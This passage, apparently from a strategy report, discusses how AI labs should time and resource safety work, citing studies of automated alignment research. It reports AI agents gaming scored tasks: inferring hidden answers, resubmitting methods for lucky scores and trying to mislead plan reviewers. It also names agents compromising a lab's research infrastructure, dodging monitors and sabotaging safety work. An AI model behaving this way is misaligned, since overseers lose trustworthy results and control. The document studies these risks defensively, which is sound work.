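Anthropic's earlier policy also included a buffer based on scale, a sixfold increase, which would have adjusted to the pace automatically. At the policy's illustrative rate of ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes about ten months, and at twice that pace about five. But some of Anthropic's tests were not designed to establish the buffer. The company said it could not confidently predict what a model would be able to do after a sixfold increase, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk small while capabilities improved smoothly, and acknowledged that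 it might need numerical predictions later.

Suppose a lab produces a new model every 16 weeks and needs six weeks to test it. If the pace of progress triples and each model brings the same gain as before, a new one arrives about every five weeks, before the tests on the last one are finished. Making the tests 1.5 times faster cuts them to four weeks, which leaves little more than a week to interpret the results, fix any problems and consult outsiders. If the lab keeps to 16 weeks instead, each model brings three times the usual gain, and the results from one model become much less useful for predicting those of the next.

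## Choosing which safety work to do first

A lab that is still testing one model when the next arrives has few people free for other safety work. It could postpone some of that work until AI systems can do most of it cheaply. But if it postpones the wrong project, it will lack a safeguard when a dangerous model arrives, and if it starts the wrong one now, experienced staff will spend months on something that agents could later have finished in a week.

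### Ord's argument about timing

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when to do different kinds of work against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. His main reason for waiting is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was more urgent, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

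Ord also gives four reasons for doing certain kinds of work early:

- Course setting: a group that is heading the wrong way loses less if it finds out sooner.
- Self-improvement: skills and efficient organisations pay off for longer if people acquire them early.
- Growth: some labour produces more labour. Ord thought that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well yield a hundred hours of work later.
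- Serial depth: some work has many stages, and each has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks has less than a tenth of the expected value when people do it decades early, and that early work on growth or course setting is worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended putting more effort into growth, self-improvement and course setting over the following decade, and more into research on specific risks after that. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives a field enough standing to attract more researchers.

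### What changes when the deadline is close

Ord was planning for a deadline 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of AI experts. Growth is a strong reason to start early when the deadline is that distant, but a weak one when it is two years away. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, a movement that works on AI risk among other causes, has grown 10% to 25% a year. At 25%, a community would grow about 265-fold in 25 years if nothing slowed it, but only about 1.6-fold in two.

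Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, matters more when timelines are short. Ord was unsure how early it required people to start, but noted that examples from business suggested a couple of years at most. That much lead time could take up all of a two-year plan, rather than a small part of a 25-year one.

Nearsightedness is less of a problem when the threat is close, because the lab can study models that resemble the dangerous ones. But the lab also has a new reason to wait. Ord mentioned in passing that later tools might make research easier, and a lab's later tools could include thousands of AI researchers. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes how some people conclude from this that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", and that what people do now therefore makes little difference.

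Somebody still has to do the work that makes AI labour useful when it arrives. This work is the lab's version of Ord's growth. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes pipeline automation, where AI runs a process that people designed, from research automation, where AI also comes up with the ideas. The post argues that AI can already run many safety pipelines. It expresses much more doubt that current models can do the research itself, but says people can prepare for models that will.

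*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better* quotes a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of how much work AI might add. In what he calls quite an optimistic case, AI triples the pace of a lab's work for one year and speeds it up tenfold for another. The lab would do 13 years' worth of work in those two years, or 11 more than usual. Greenblatt expects it to lose perhaps half of that benefit to integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular, which leaves about six extra years of work.

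If early preparation cut the loss from half to a quarter, the lab would gain nearly three more years' worth of work. The few people building pipelines today would be unlikely to get that much done if they did the research themselves instead.

### How far to discount work that AI may do later

*Which questions can't we punt*, a Forethought post about AI strategy research, recommends postponing questions that will be much easier to answer with AI's help. It focuses on the period before AI and extra human attention increase capacity for such research 100-fold. The post's guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. For questions about later stages, such as how to govern superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it advises researchers to assume the work can wait unless they have a specific reason to do it now. It still recommends a quick first analysis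 of many postponed questions, partly in case postponing them was a mistake.

A commenter on the post used arithmetic to argue that researchers should do less of this work but not drop it. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of later receiving over 100 times as much work as people could do on it now, and a 50% chance of receiving no appreciable extra work. Work done now keeps less than 1% of its value if the extra work comes, and all of it otherwise, so its expected value is roughly halved. If the chance of extra work is 90%, the expected value falls to about a tenth.

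The commenter then assumed that each extra unit of work is worth less in proportion to the total already done. On that assumption, a lab should divide its staff between equally important problems according to each problem's chance of *not* getting the help. With 16 researchers and three problems, that gives:

| Chance that AI does the work later | Chance that it doesn't | Researchers to assign now |
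|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 |

One of the post's authors accepted the arithmetic but thought that chances above 90% were often reasonable. People living before the industrial revolution, for example, could have safely predicted that humanity would be able to do far more thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. The commenter expected few problems to reach 90%, because people may need the answer sooner than expected, AI may improve faster at engineering than at conceptual work, and researchers outside the labs may not have access to the best tools.

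Access is much less of a problem inside a lab. But for AI to do the work in time, it has to be capable enough, the lab has to assign it to the problem, and the results have to arrive before the lab needs them. Suppose the lab puts the chance that AI will be capable enough at 90%, the chance that it will then assign AI to the problem at 70%, and the chance that the results will then arrive in time at 80%. The overall chance is only about 50%, which moves the problem from the bottom row of the table to the middle one.

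Another commenter pointed out that strategy research consists almost entirely of thinking. Other preparations depend on things that extra thinking doesn't speed up, and postponing those can be risky, especially if later stages of AI development move quickly.

### Five questions to ask about each project

Most of a lab's safety work involves more than thinking, so the lab needs to look at what each project depends on:

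- How much of the work takes a fixed amount of time, however much labour is available?
- Does it need people to make judgements or reach agreements?
- Does the lab need the result before it can trust AI researchers?
- How easily can people check the results?
- How closely does the work depend on today's models?

A lab has reason to start safety work now if the work involves fixed delays, requires people to agree, or has to establish trust, because later AI labour can't make up for a late start. Work is safer to leave for later AI if people can easily check the results. The lab also has reason to postpone work that depends closely on today's models, since it may have to be redone. But current agents may already be able to do work that is easy to check, so the lab should try them on it before postponing it.

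Fixed delays can force a lab to start one project before another that it needs sooner. Suppose a lab needs better monitoring in 12 months and better security in 30. Monitoring will take four months to build and security will take 26. The lab can wait eight months before starting on monitoring, but it has to start on security within four.

Human judgement can be a bottleneck even for work done entirely on a computer. David Demitri Africa, who writes about strategy for alignment research, thinks AI can help people brainstorm ways to turn a safety concern into a precise problem, but can't replace the judgement needed to tell whether the problem captures the concern. He thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months. He would therefore stop funding extra capacity to carry out research, and spend heavily on researchers with good taste and the infrastructure to support them. The 18 months is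 a guess, and he warns that sudden gains in AI's reasoning could let AI do this work too.

### Sorting seven projects

Most safety projects combine work the lab should start now with work that can wait, so dividing each project is more useful than ranking them all.

| Project | Start now | Leave for later AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Security upgrades | Buying hardware, changing how staff work | Much of the search for software flaws |
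| Dangerous-capability tests | Defining the danger level, timing skilled people on the tasks | Writing more tasks, running them on each model |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Logs, a shutdown procedure, a first set of alarms | Adjusting the alarms to each model |
| Interpretability tools | Deciding what counts as a good explanation | Applying the tools to each model |
| Tests of AI-written safety research | Collecting research with known errors | Producing variations on errors that people already understand |
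| Agreements with governments | Building contacts, settling what to report and when | Drafting and background research |
| Plans for aligning superintelligence | Clarifying basic concepts | Most of the rest |

Security work has the longest fixed delays, so the lab should start on the rest of it without waiting for AI that is better at finding software flaws.

For dangerous-capability tests, people have to attempt the tasks themselves and decide, before seeing a model's results, what level of ability is dangerous. Once people have tried out a kind of task, writing more of that kind is much easier to delegate to AI.

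Labs need monitoring now because they already run very large numbers of agents. They will have to adjust their alarms as models change, but logs and a shutdown procedure will remain useful. A short-staffed team should therefore build the logs and shutdown procedure first and accept fairly crude alarms for a while.

Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, are harder to prioritise. A tool can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong, and a lab that can't recognise the error would only get more wrong explanations by adding AI labour. The lab could set a standard for judging tools by training small models with a known hidden behaviour and checking whether a tool finds it. Tools designed for today's models may also work badly on later ones. It makes sense for a few experienced researchers to work on the standards now and for the lab to leave the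 larger job of building the tools until later.

A lab needs tests for AI-written safety research before it relies on that research. If it asked an untrusted model to design the tests, it would be relying on the model to reveal its own faults. People can start by planting errors in finished research and counting how many a reviewer finds.

Measuring how reliably an AI reviewer catches errors takes longer than one might expect. Suppose a reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%, so it might be missing almost a third of errors. A more precise estimate could require 200 test cases, which would take 100 days of expert time if each took an expert half a day to prepare. The lab also needs to test both honest mistakes and deliberate sabotage, because a reviewer's performance on the first is a poor guide to its performance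 on the second.

Agreements with governments depend on people outside the lab, who have their own priorities and procedures. AI can draft a proposal overnight, but officials still have to understand it, consult others and decide whether they trust the company. Some arrangements may also need new laws.

Plans for aligning superintelligence are the best safety work to postpone. *Which questions can't we punt* suggests postponing much of the work that assumes superintelligence will arrive in a world otherwise like today's, though it acknowledges that working on the problem directly is reasonable on some views. It favors studying misalignment in earlier systems and building systems that people could later trust with harder problems.

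### Minimum measures for automated research

A lab also has to know when each safeguard must be ready. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) proposed four measures and tied them to two levels of AI capability. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking.

| Capability level | What the lab should have in place by then |
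|---|---|
| AI agents automate most internal research and engineering | People who thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the lab trains and tests its models and assures their safety |
| | Tools that detect agents seriously misusing compute |
| AI agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Rapid disclosure of potentially catastrophic risks to the home government |
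| | Security that prevents AI systems, insiders and well-resourced attackers from stealing critical software |

Each measure addresses a particular danger. Misaligned agents might falsify safety experiments, and people who no longer understood the work could miss it. Agents might also use compute meant for experiments to look for ways around their monitors. If capabilities improved rapidly inside a lab, governments might learn of a new threat too late to respond. A stolen model might also keep improving under the control of whoever took it.

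#### When most research counts as automated

Clymer and colleagues consider most of a lab's research automated if giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers would.

Anthropic may already have reached the point where losing AI would slow its progress more than laying off half its staff. METR's estimates imply that AI multiplies the company's progress by about 1.7, so without AI it would keep about 59% of its present pace. Laying off half the staff would leave 50% if progress depended only on labour, so the layoffs would be worse. If labour and compute had equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the layoffs would leave about 67%, so losing AI would be worse. METR's estimate is uncertain, but a lab in Anthropic's position shouldn't plan as if this point were still years away.

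#### When progress becomes dangerous

The paper's other level is potentially much higher. At this level, agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues note that AI may never reach this level, and propose no specific metric for it.

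They describe both levels as tools for communication, not triggers for action. A lab that waited until it reached these levels to start preparing would be too late, because most safety practices take over two years to prepare. Security against the most capable attackers takes years of concerted effort, so the lab may have to start on it first, even though its deadline comes later.

#### What labs have done since

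Labs have taken some steps towards these measures. For its sabotage risk reports, Anthropic's staff must examine how a model might undermine their work. But they can no longer read all of the code carefully. Clymer and colleagues advise against relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI, so AI code review doesn't solve the problem by itself.

On misuse detection, OpenAI discovered only afterwards that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. Confining Astra to higher-security environments was a step towards protecting all of the lab's critical software against well-resourced attackers, but it fell far short of that.

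Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no mechanism for tracking models in internal use. Governments can learn something about those models from Anthropic's published reports, but a report that follows the company's own publication schedule can't replace a channel for urgent warnings.

### Objections and replies

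#### Waiting may leave too little time

A lab that postpones safety work needs a period in which AI is capable enough to do that work but not yet dangerous enough to require it. This period could be very short. If each of the two years of fast work in Greenblatt's calculation lasted only three months, the lab would gain about 1.4 extra years of work instead of about six. Even 1.4 is probably too high, because a two-month delay in getting agents to work on real projects would use up most of a three-month period.

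Building pipelines in advance reduces the delay. The lab can also lengthen the period by slowing its capabilities work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* considers this restraint extremely important, because people have to make time for automated safety research as well as put effort into it. Slowing down is much easier for a lab with a comfortable lead, so the objection is strongest for labs in a close race.

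#### AI labour may go to capabilities first

Even if AI could do the safety work, a lab might use it for capabilities research instead. Capabilities research brings in revenue and often has clearer measures of success. Safety researchers might therefore not get the agents they were counting on.

The lab can reserve a share of its AI labour for safety in advance and prepare projects that agents can start on immediately. *Which questions can't we punt* suggests, in its discussion, that people may have considerable influence over whether AI help arrives in time. If so, securing that help could be worth more than having people do the postponed research themselves. But promises about compute are hard to keep when customers want more of it than the lab has. The lab should therefore discount its promise when it estimates how much work AI will do later, as in the example with the 70% chance.

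#### Early work may become obsolete

Ord's nearsightedness argument applies strongly to safety methods built around one model. A team could spend six months building a detector for one kind of deception, and the detector could then fail on the next model because that model reasons differently. The lab would also have overpaid, since cheaper AI labour would have let it build the same detector later for much less.

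Early work can still teach people what good results look like. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* compares this to hiring, which is easier when the employer knows how to do the job. Researchers who have built a detector by hand will be better at judging detectors built by agents. This benefit only justifies doing enough early work to learn from, so the lab should prefer small trials to finished products wherever it expects the models to change.

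#### Timelines may turn out to be long

A lab that prepares for 2027 may neglect work that would matter more if the critical period came in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. He describes transformative AI as AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he added that he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

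Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) argues that people should plan for this whole range of dates. Ord thinks the community working on AI risk probably undervalues projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have if transformative AI were certain to arrive later.

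A commenter on the post has much shorter timelines, with a 50% chance of full AI R&D automation in less than five years, though the two forecasts concern different events. If the five-year project has to finish before automation, that chance halves its expected value. Going by the deadline alone, even the commenter should choose the five-year project over a quick one if it would otherwise do more than twice as much good.

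The commenter still thinks most people should focus on short timelines because they can have more influence there, partly because the risk is higher and it is easier to design work for a world that has changed less. Work aimed at short timelines also tends to remain useful if timelines are long, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if they are short. Forethought agrees that short-timeline work builds a research community that can later move on to other problems, but warns that putting off all long-timeline work has drawbacks.

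Forethought also estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI R&D is fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in the later scenario. To do as much good in the earlier one, people would have to reduce the risk of takeover by 30% to 50% more. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would manage this, because skilled people would be scarcer than money. Funders probably have more influence if timelines are longer.

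By that reasoning, a lab's safety team has more reason than most to concentrate on the next few years. It would lose little by also starting on security and contacts with government, which take years to build and would still be useful in 2035. If progress slowed, the wasted work would mainly be what the team had tailored most closely to today's models.

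## Giving safety research enough AI labour and compute

A lab that leaves safety work for later AI labour is betting that this labour will speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. It also matters which speeds up first. If capabilities research becomes ten times faster in 2028 and safety research only in 2030, the lab will make 20 years' worth of capability progress before safety research speeds up. If safety research speeds up two years earlier than capabilities research, safety teams can work faster during those years while models are still changing at the old pace. Anthropic wants to automate alignment research so that safety can keep pace with capabilities, but some alignment research is much harder to automate than capabilities research.

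### Which research speeds up first

The order depends on how easily researchers can check their results, how long their tasks run, how much compute they need and what the company rewards.

Results are easier to check in capabilities research than in safety research. Capabilities researchers usually have a number to improve, such as a benchmark score or the cost of a training run. An agent can make a change, read the score and try again, and the lab can use the same score to train better agents. Safety researchers often have no such number for what they want to know, such as whether a model behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. No lab can safely run the direct test, which would be to give the model enough power to take over and see what it does.

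Some safety work is easier to check. Tests for dangerous capabilities involve a lot of engineering, and so does AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned. Control researchers also need many examples of attempted sabotage to test their monitors on, and even mediocre examples are useful. Alignment theory is very hard to check, because it depends on new insights and people often can't tell whether they are making progress.

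Safety research may have an advantage because many of its experiments take minutes or hours, while capabilities experiments often get slower as models improve. To find out whether a new training method makes a model better at week-long tasks, capabilities researchers have to let the model attempt some, or find a quicker test that predicts the result. Some capabilities research avoids this slowdown. People who make training cheaper can hold the model's abilities constant, and people who work on pretraining can measure how well a model predicts text.

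Safety research keeps this advantage only while short experiments are a good guide to what models do over long tasks, and that may not last. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that harder alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

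The best reason to think safety research could keep up with capabilities research is that much of it needs less compute. Improving pretraining takes large experiments, whereas theory, writing tests and much of AI control research need few chips, so extra AI labour should help them more. This doesn't apply to safety methods that researchers have to test on frontier models.

Company incentives favour capabilities research unless a lab's leaders counter them. Leaders could, for example, let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it for capabilities research.

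Misaligned models might also do capabilities work properly while holding back on safety work. Nobody knows how likely this is, so a lab should plan for honest and dishonest models separately instead of averaging the two cases. Even with honest models, capabilities research would probably speed up first because its results are easier to check.

### What automated safety researchers have achieved

#### A problem with a single score

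In Anthropic's April 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared AI agents with two human researchers at finding ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, and the humans closed 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate sandboxes for five days, proposing their own methods, sharing findings on a forum, and sending predictions to a server that returned a score. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion, so each training run took less than two hours.

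The agents worked for 800 hours, while the researchers worked for about 112, assuming eight-hour days. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid researchers in their later study, the researchers' time would have cost about $17,000. The agents cost about $18,000, so they got much further for similar money.

The 97% is also probably too high, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and tune their methods to the test. Results on new data are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method closed 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding. The coding result was about double the human one. The second-best method closed 75% on maths but made the model worse at coding.

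When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, within the noise. They tried only one method, with a simple way of scoring answers, and suspect a better set-up might have worked. Still, the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with.

The study also found that the agents' results depended on how people directed them. Agents that each started from a different, deliberately vague direction did much better than agents left to choose their own, which soon settled on the same few ideas. Imposing a fixed workflow made the agents perform worse, because it stopped them from running a small experiment before committing to a large one.

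#### Ten known failures

Chen and colleagues asked agents to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method had to improve the model's results on all of them to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

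For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are stronger evidence than a high score on one dataset, although the largest of these models were far smaller than frontier models.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking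 the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winning method is.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found that the two groups performed about equally well. They suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem. But varied starting points helped a lot in the weak-to-strong study, so it is too early to generalise from either result.

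The most relevant test for a frontier lab used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. This result is more encouraging than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training.

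#### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differs from what a tabular model can handle. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use, and GPU time. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

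One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. Their initial hypotheses were also much like the authors', but they abandoned promising ones after testing them on small, unsuitable datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

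Both agents finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have saved the papers. They also asked AI reviewers for feedback, but mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

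For now, a lab can reasonably give agents safety problems whose solutions can be scored reliably. It should keep experienced people in charge of problems where someone has to decide what counts as an answer.

### How safety research can be wrong without anyone noticing

Some agents cheat. In the weak-to-strong study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched the system, agents found new ones.

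Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In some others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. No method that cheated became a headline result. But Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases, so it may have missed some tricks by classing them as reasonable. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

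Honest mistakes could be harder to find. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI-written research could convince a lab that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Their concern is work that requires judgement and where people's own judgement is unreliable, such as deciding what a test on a small model implies about a much stronger one. They give several reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to catch than errors in human research:

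- Agents learn from human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. An agent might, for example, put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which could tip off the model taking it.
- Copies of a model share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may rush.
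- Future research may use arguments that people can't follow.

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when a lab combines evidence from many studies. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Ten AI-written studies then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. If they all depend on one assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it falls only to about 11%. The lab could wrongly treat the studies as independent even if each one reported its results accurately.

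Human researchers share assumptions too, and whole fields have believed things that turned out to be false. Other sciences usually correct their mistakes when later experiments fail. A lab may not get that chance, because the failed experiment could be the release of a misaligned model.

Somewhat reassuringly, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. But people could understand these methods, and the problem had a clear score. Wen and colleagues expect agents to produce ideas that are harder to verify if labs train them only to get better results.

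### Testing AI-written research

#### Problems with known answers

A lab can measure how often agents are right by giving them problems it has already solved. The answers mustn't be in the agents' training data, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects that people finished after that data ends. The lab could give an agent the notes and code from halfway through a project and compare what it does next with what the researchers did. The lab will need new problems for each model, since later models' training data may include the old answers.

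Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing AI-assisted review on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. If non-experts with AI help reach the same verdict as the experts, the method may also help experts with problems that are too hard for them alone.

The test set for AI reviewers has to include good research as well as bad, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every planted error and still be useless. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer examined the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds and never accepted one. It noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later described, but since both papers were poor, nobody knows whether it could recognise good research or would have rejected any paper.

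#### Independent replication

Repeating an experiment with another copy of the same agent catches results due to chance, but not a mistake that both copies make. A useful replication should use a different model, newly written code and different data. Ideally, the second agent would see only the question, not the first agent's analysis. Some results also need a person to replicate them, because models from different developers may have learned from similar data.

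Good records make replication easier. Chen and colleagues required agents to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its result. The agents couldn't change this description afterwards to make a lucky result look planned. A monitor compared the description with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way.

Replication should also cover the conditions in which the lab will use the result. The weak-to-strong methods seemed to work very well on the original data, but they worked less consistently on new tasks, and in production training any improvement was indistinguishable from noise. Replicating only the first experiment would have left a lab far too confident in the methods.

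#### Human audits

When there are too many results to check, people can audit a random sample. If experts examine 60 randomly chosen results from a batch of 1,600 and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence), or about 80 bad results. If tests show that the experts notice only half of planted errors, the limit rises to about 10%. It could be higher still if agents make mistakes unlike the planted ones.

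Random audits are good for estimating overall quality but will miss most individual errors. The lab should therefore also audit every result that a decision to train or release a model depends on. People without a stake in the decision should do some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A lab could also ask outside assessors to examine its AI-written safety research.

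### When human checking becomes the limit

All of these tests take expert time. Spending four hours checking each of the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues would take one person about 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because grading was so slow.

Agents are also much cheaper than experts. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in AI use, excluding the chips for its experiments, so one hour of work from a researcher who costs $150 an hour costs as much as about 37 agent-hours. A lab that chooses labour on price alone will end up with a lot of research that nobody has checked.

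If a safety team's experts have 150 hours a week for checking results and each result takes five hours, they can check 30 a week. When agents produce only 20 a week, adding more agents helps. Once agents produce 200, the team can check only 15% of them, and doubling the number of agents doesn't increase the number of results the team can trust. Cutting the checking time to two and a half hours per result would double that number.

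How serious this is depends on what the team wants from the research. If it is looking for a better training method, it can let agents try hundreds and check only the winners carefully. Chen and colleagues needed about ten winners, one for each failure. But if the team wants to know whether a model is safe, it has to check every important study, because an error in any of them could change the conclusion. It could ask an agent to pick out the important studies, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

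AI reviewers can take over some of the checking. Anthropic estimated that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful gain on code that skilled engineers had written, but the review would still have missed most of the bugs, and conclusions about alignment are harder to check than code.

Another option is to break a difficult judgement into smaller questions that people can answer more reliably. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgements. Existing methods also can't reliably combine the answers when their uncertainties are related, as in the example of the ten studies.

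Anthropic concluded from the weak-to-strong study that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. A lab should therefore budget experts' checking time as it budgets chips. Researchers who are good at checking should spend less time on tasks that agents can do, even tasks they enjoy and do well.

### Dividing labour and compute

The production function for labour and compute shows why agents alone may not be enough. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 (a = 0.5 and r = −1), output is

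2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L),

where K and L are compute and labour as multiples of their starting levels. Ten times the labour alone raises a safety team's output only about 1.8 times. If the team also gets three times the compute, output is 2 ÷ (1/3 + 0.1), or about 4.6 times. Tripling compute alone would give only 1.5 times.

A team that needs fewer chips gains more from agents. The table uses the same r with different, illustrative weights on compute.

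| Kind of safety work | Weight on compute (a) | Labour × 10 | Compute × 3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and designing monitoring | 0.2 | 3.6 times | 1.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Trying out training methods on small models | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |
| Testing methods on frontier models | 0.8 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |

If a lab gives its safety teams many agents but no extra chips, the teams will get the most done by concentrating on work that needs little compute. Some of this shift is sensible, but the teams would then neglect tests on frontier models. Those tests matter because, as the weak-to-strong study shows, results from small models can be misleading.

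#### Why a share of headcount is a poor budget

Many organisations think of a team's budget as a number of people. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and AI gives every team ten times the labour. The capabilities teams also get three times the compute, while the safety teams' compute stays the same. Safety still has 10% of the staff and 10% of the labour, so its share of the lab looks unchanged. But safety output rises to 1.8 times its earlier level, while capabilities output rises to 4.6 times. The ratio of safety output to capabilities output therefore falls by about 60%.

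If capabilities advance in proportion to research output, they now make about 30 months of ordinary progress during a safety project that would normally take 12 months, even though the lab has cut no safety jobs.

Giving safety and capabilities teams the same multiple of compute would solve the problem only if AI also multiplied their labour equally. If slow checking limited safety teams to five times their original useful labour, they would need about 4.3 times their original compute, instead of three times, to match the 4.6-fold rise in capabilities output. If their useful labour only doubled, no amount of compute would be enough, because their output could not exceed four times its original level. The lab would have to add people who can check results, make checking faster, or slow its capabilities work.

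The lab should therefore set separate safety budgets for experiment compute, for the compute that runs agents, and for expert checking time. It can see which is short by measuring how long experiments wait for chips and how long finished results wait for review. If chips are idle while unreviewed results pile up, giving the team more compute would be a waste.

### What labs have promised and disclosed

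OpenAI made the best-known commitment in July 2023. It promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new team called Superalignment. The team aimed to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, partly by building an automated alignment researcher.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured at the time, which is less than a fifth of its future compute. The world's stock of AI chips is estimated to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year. If a lab's compute grows at that rate, 20% of today's compute will be about 6% of the total after one year and 0.6% after three. Spreading its use over four years makes the yearly share smaller still.

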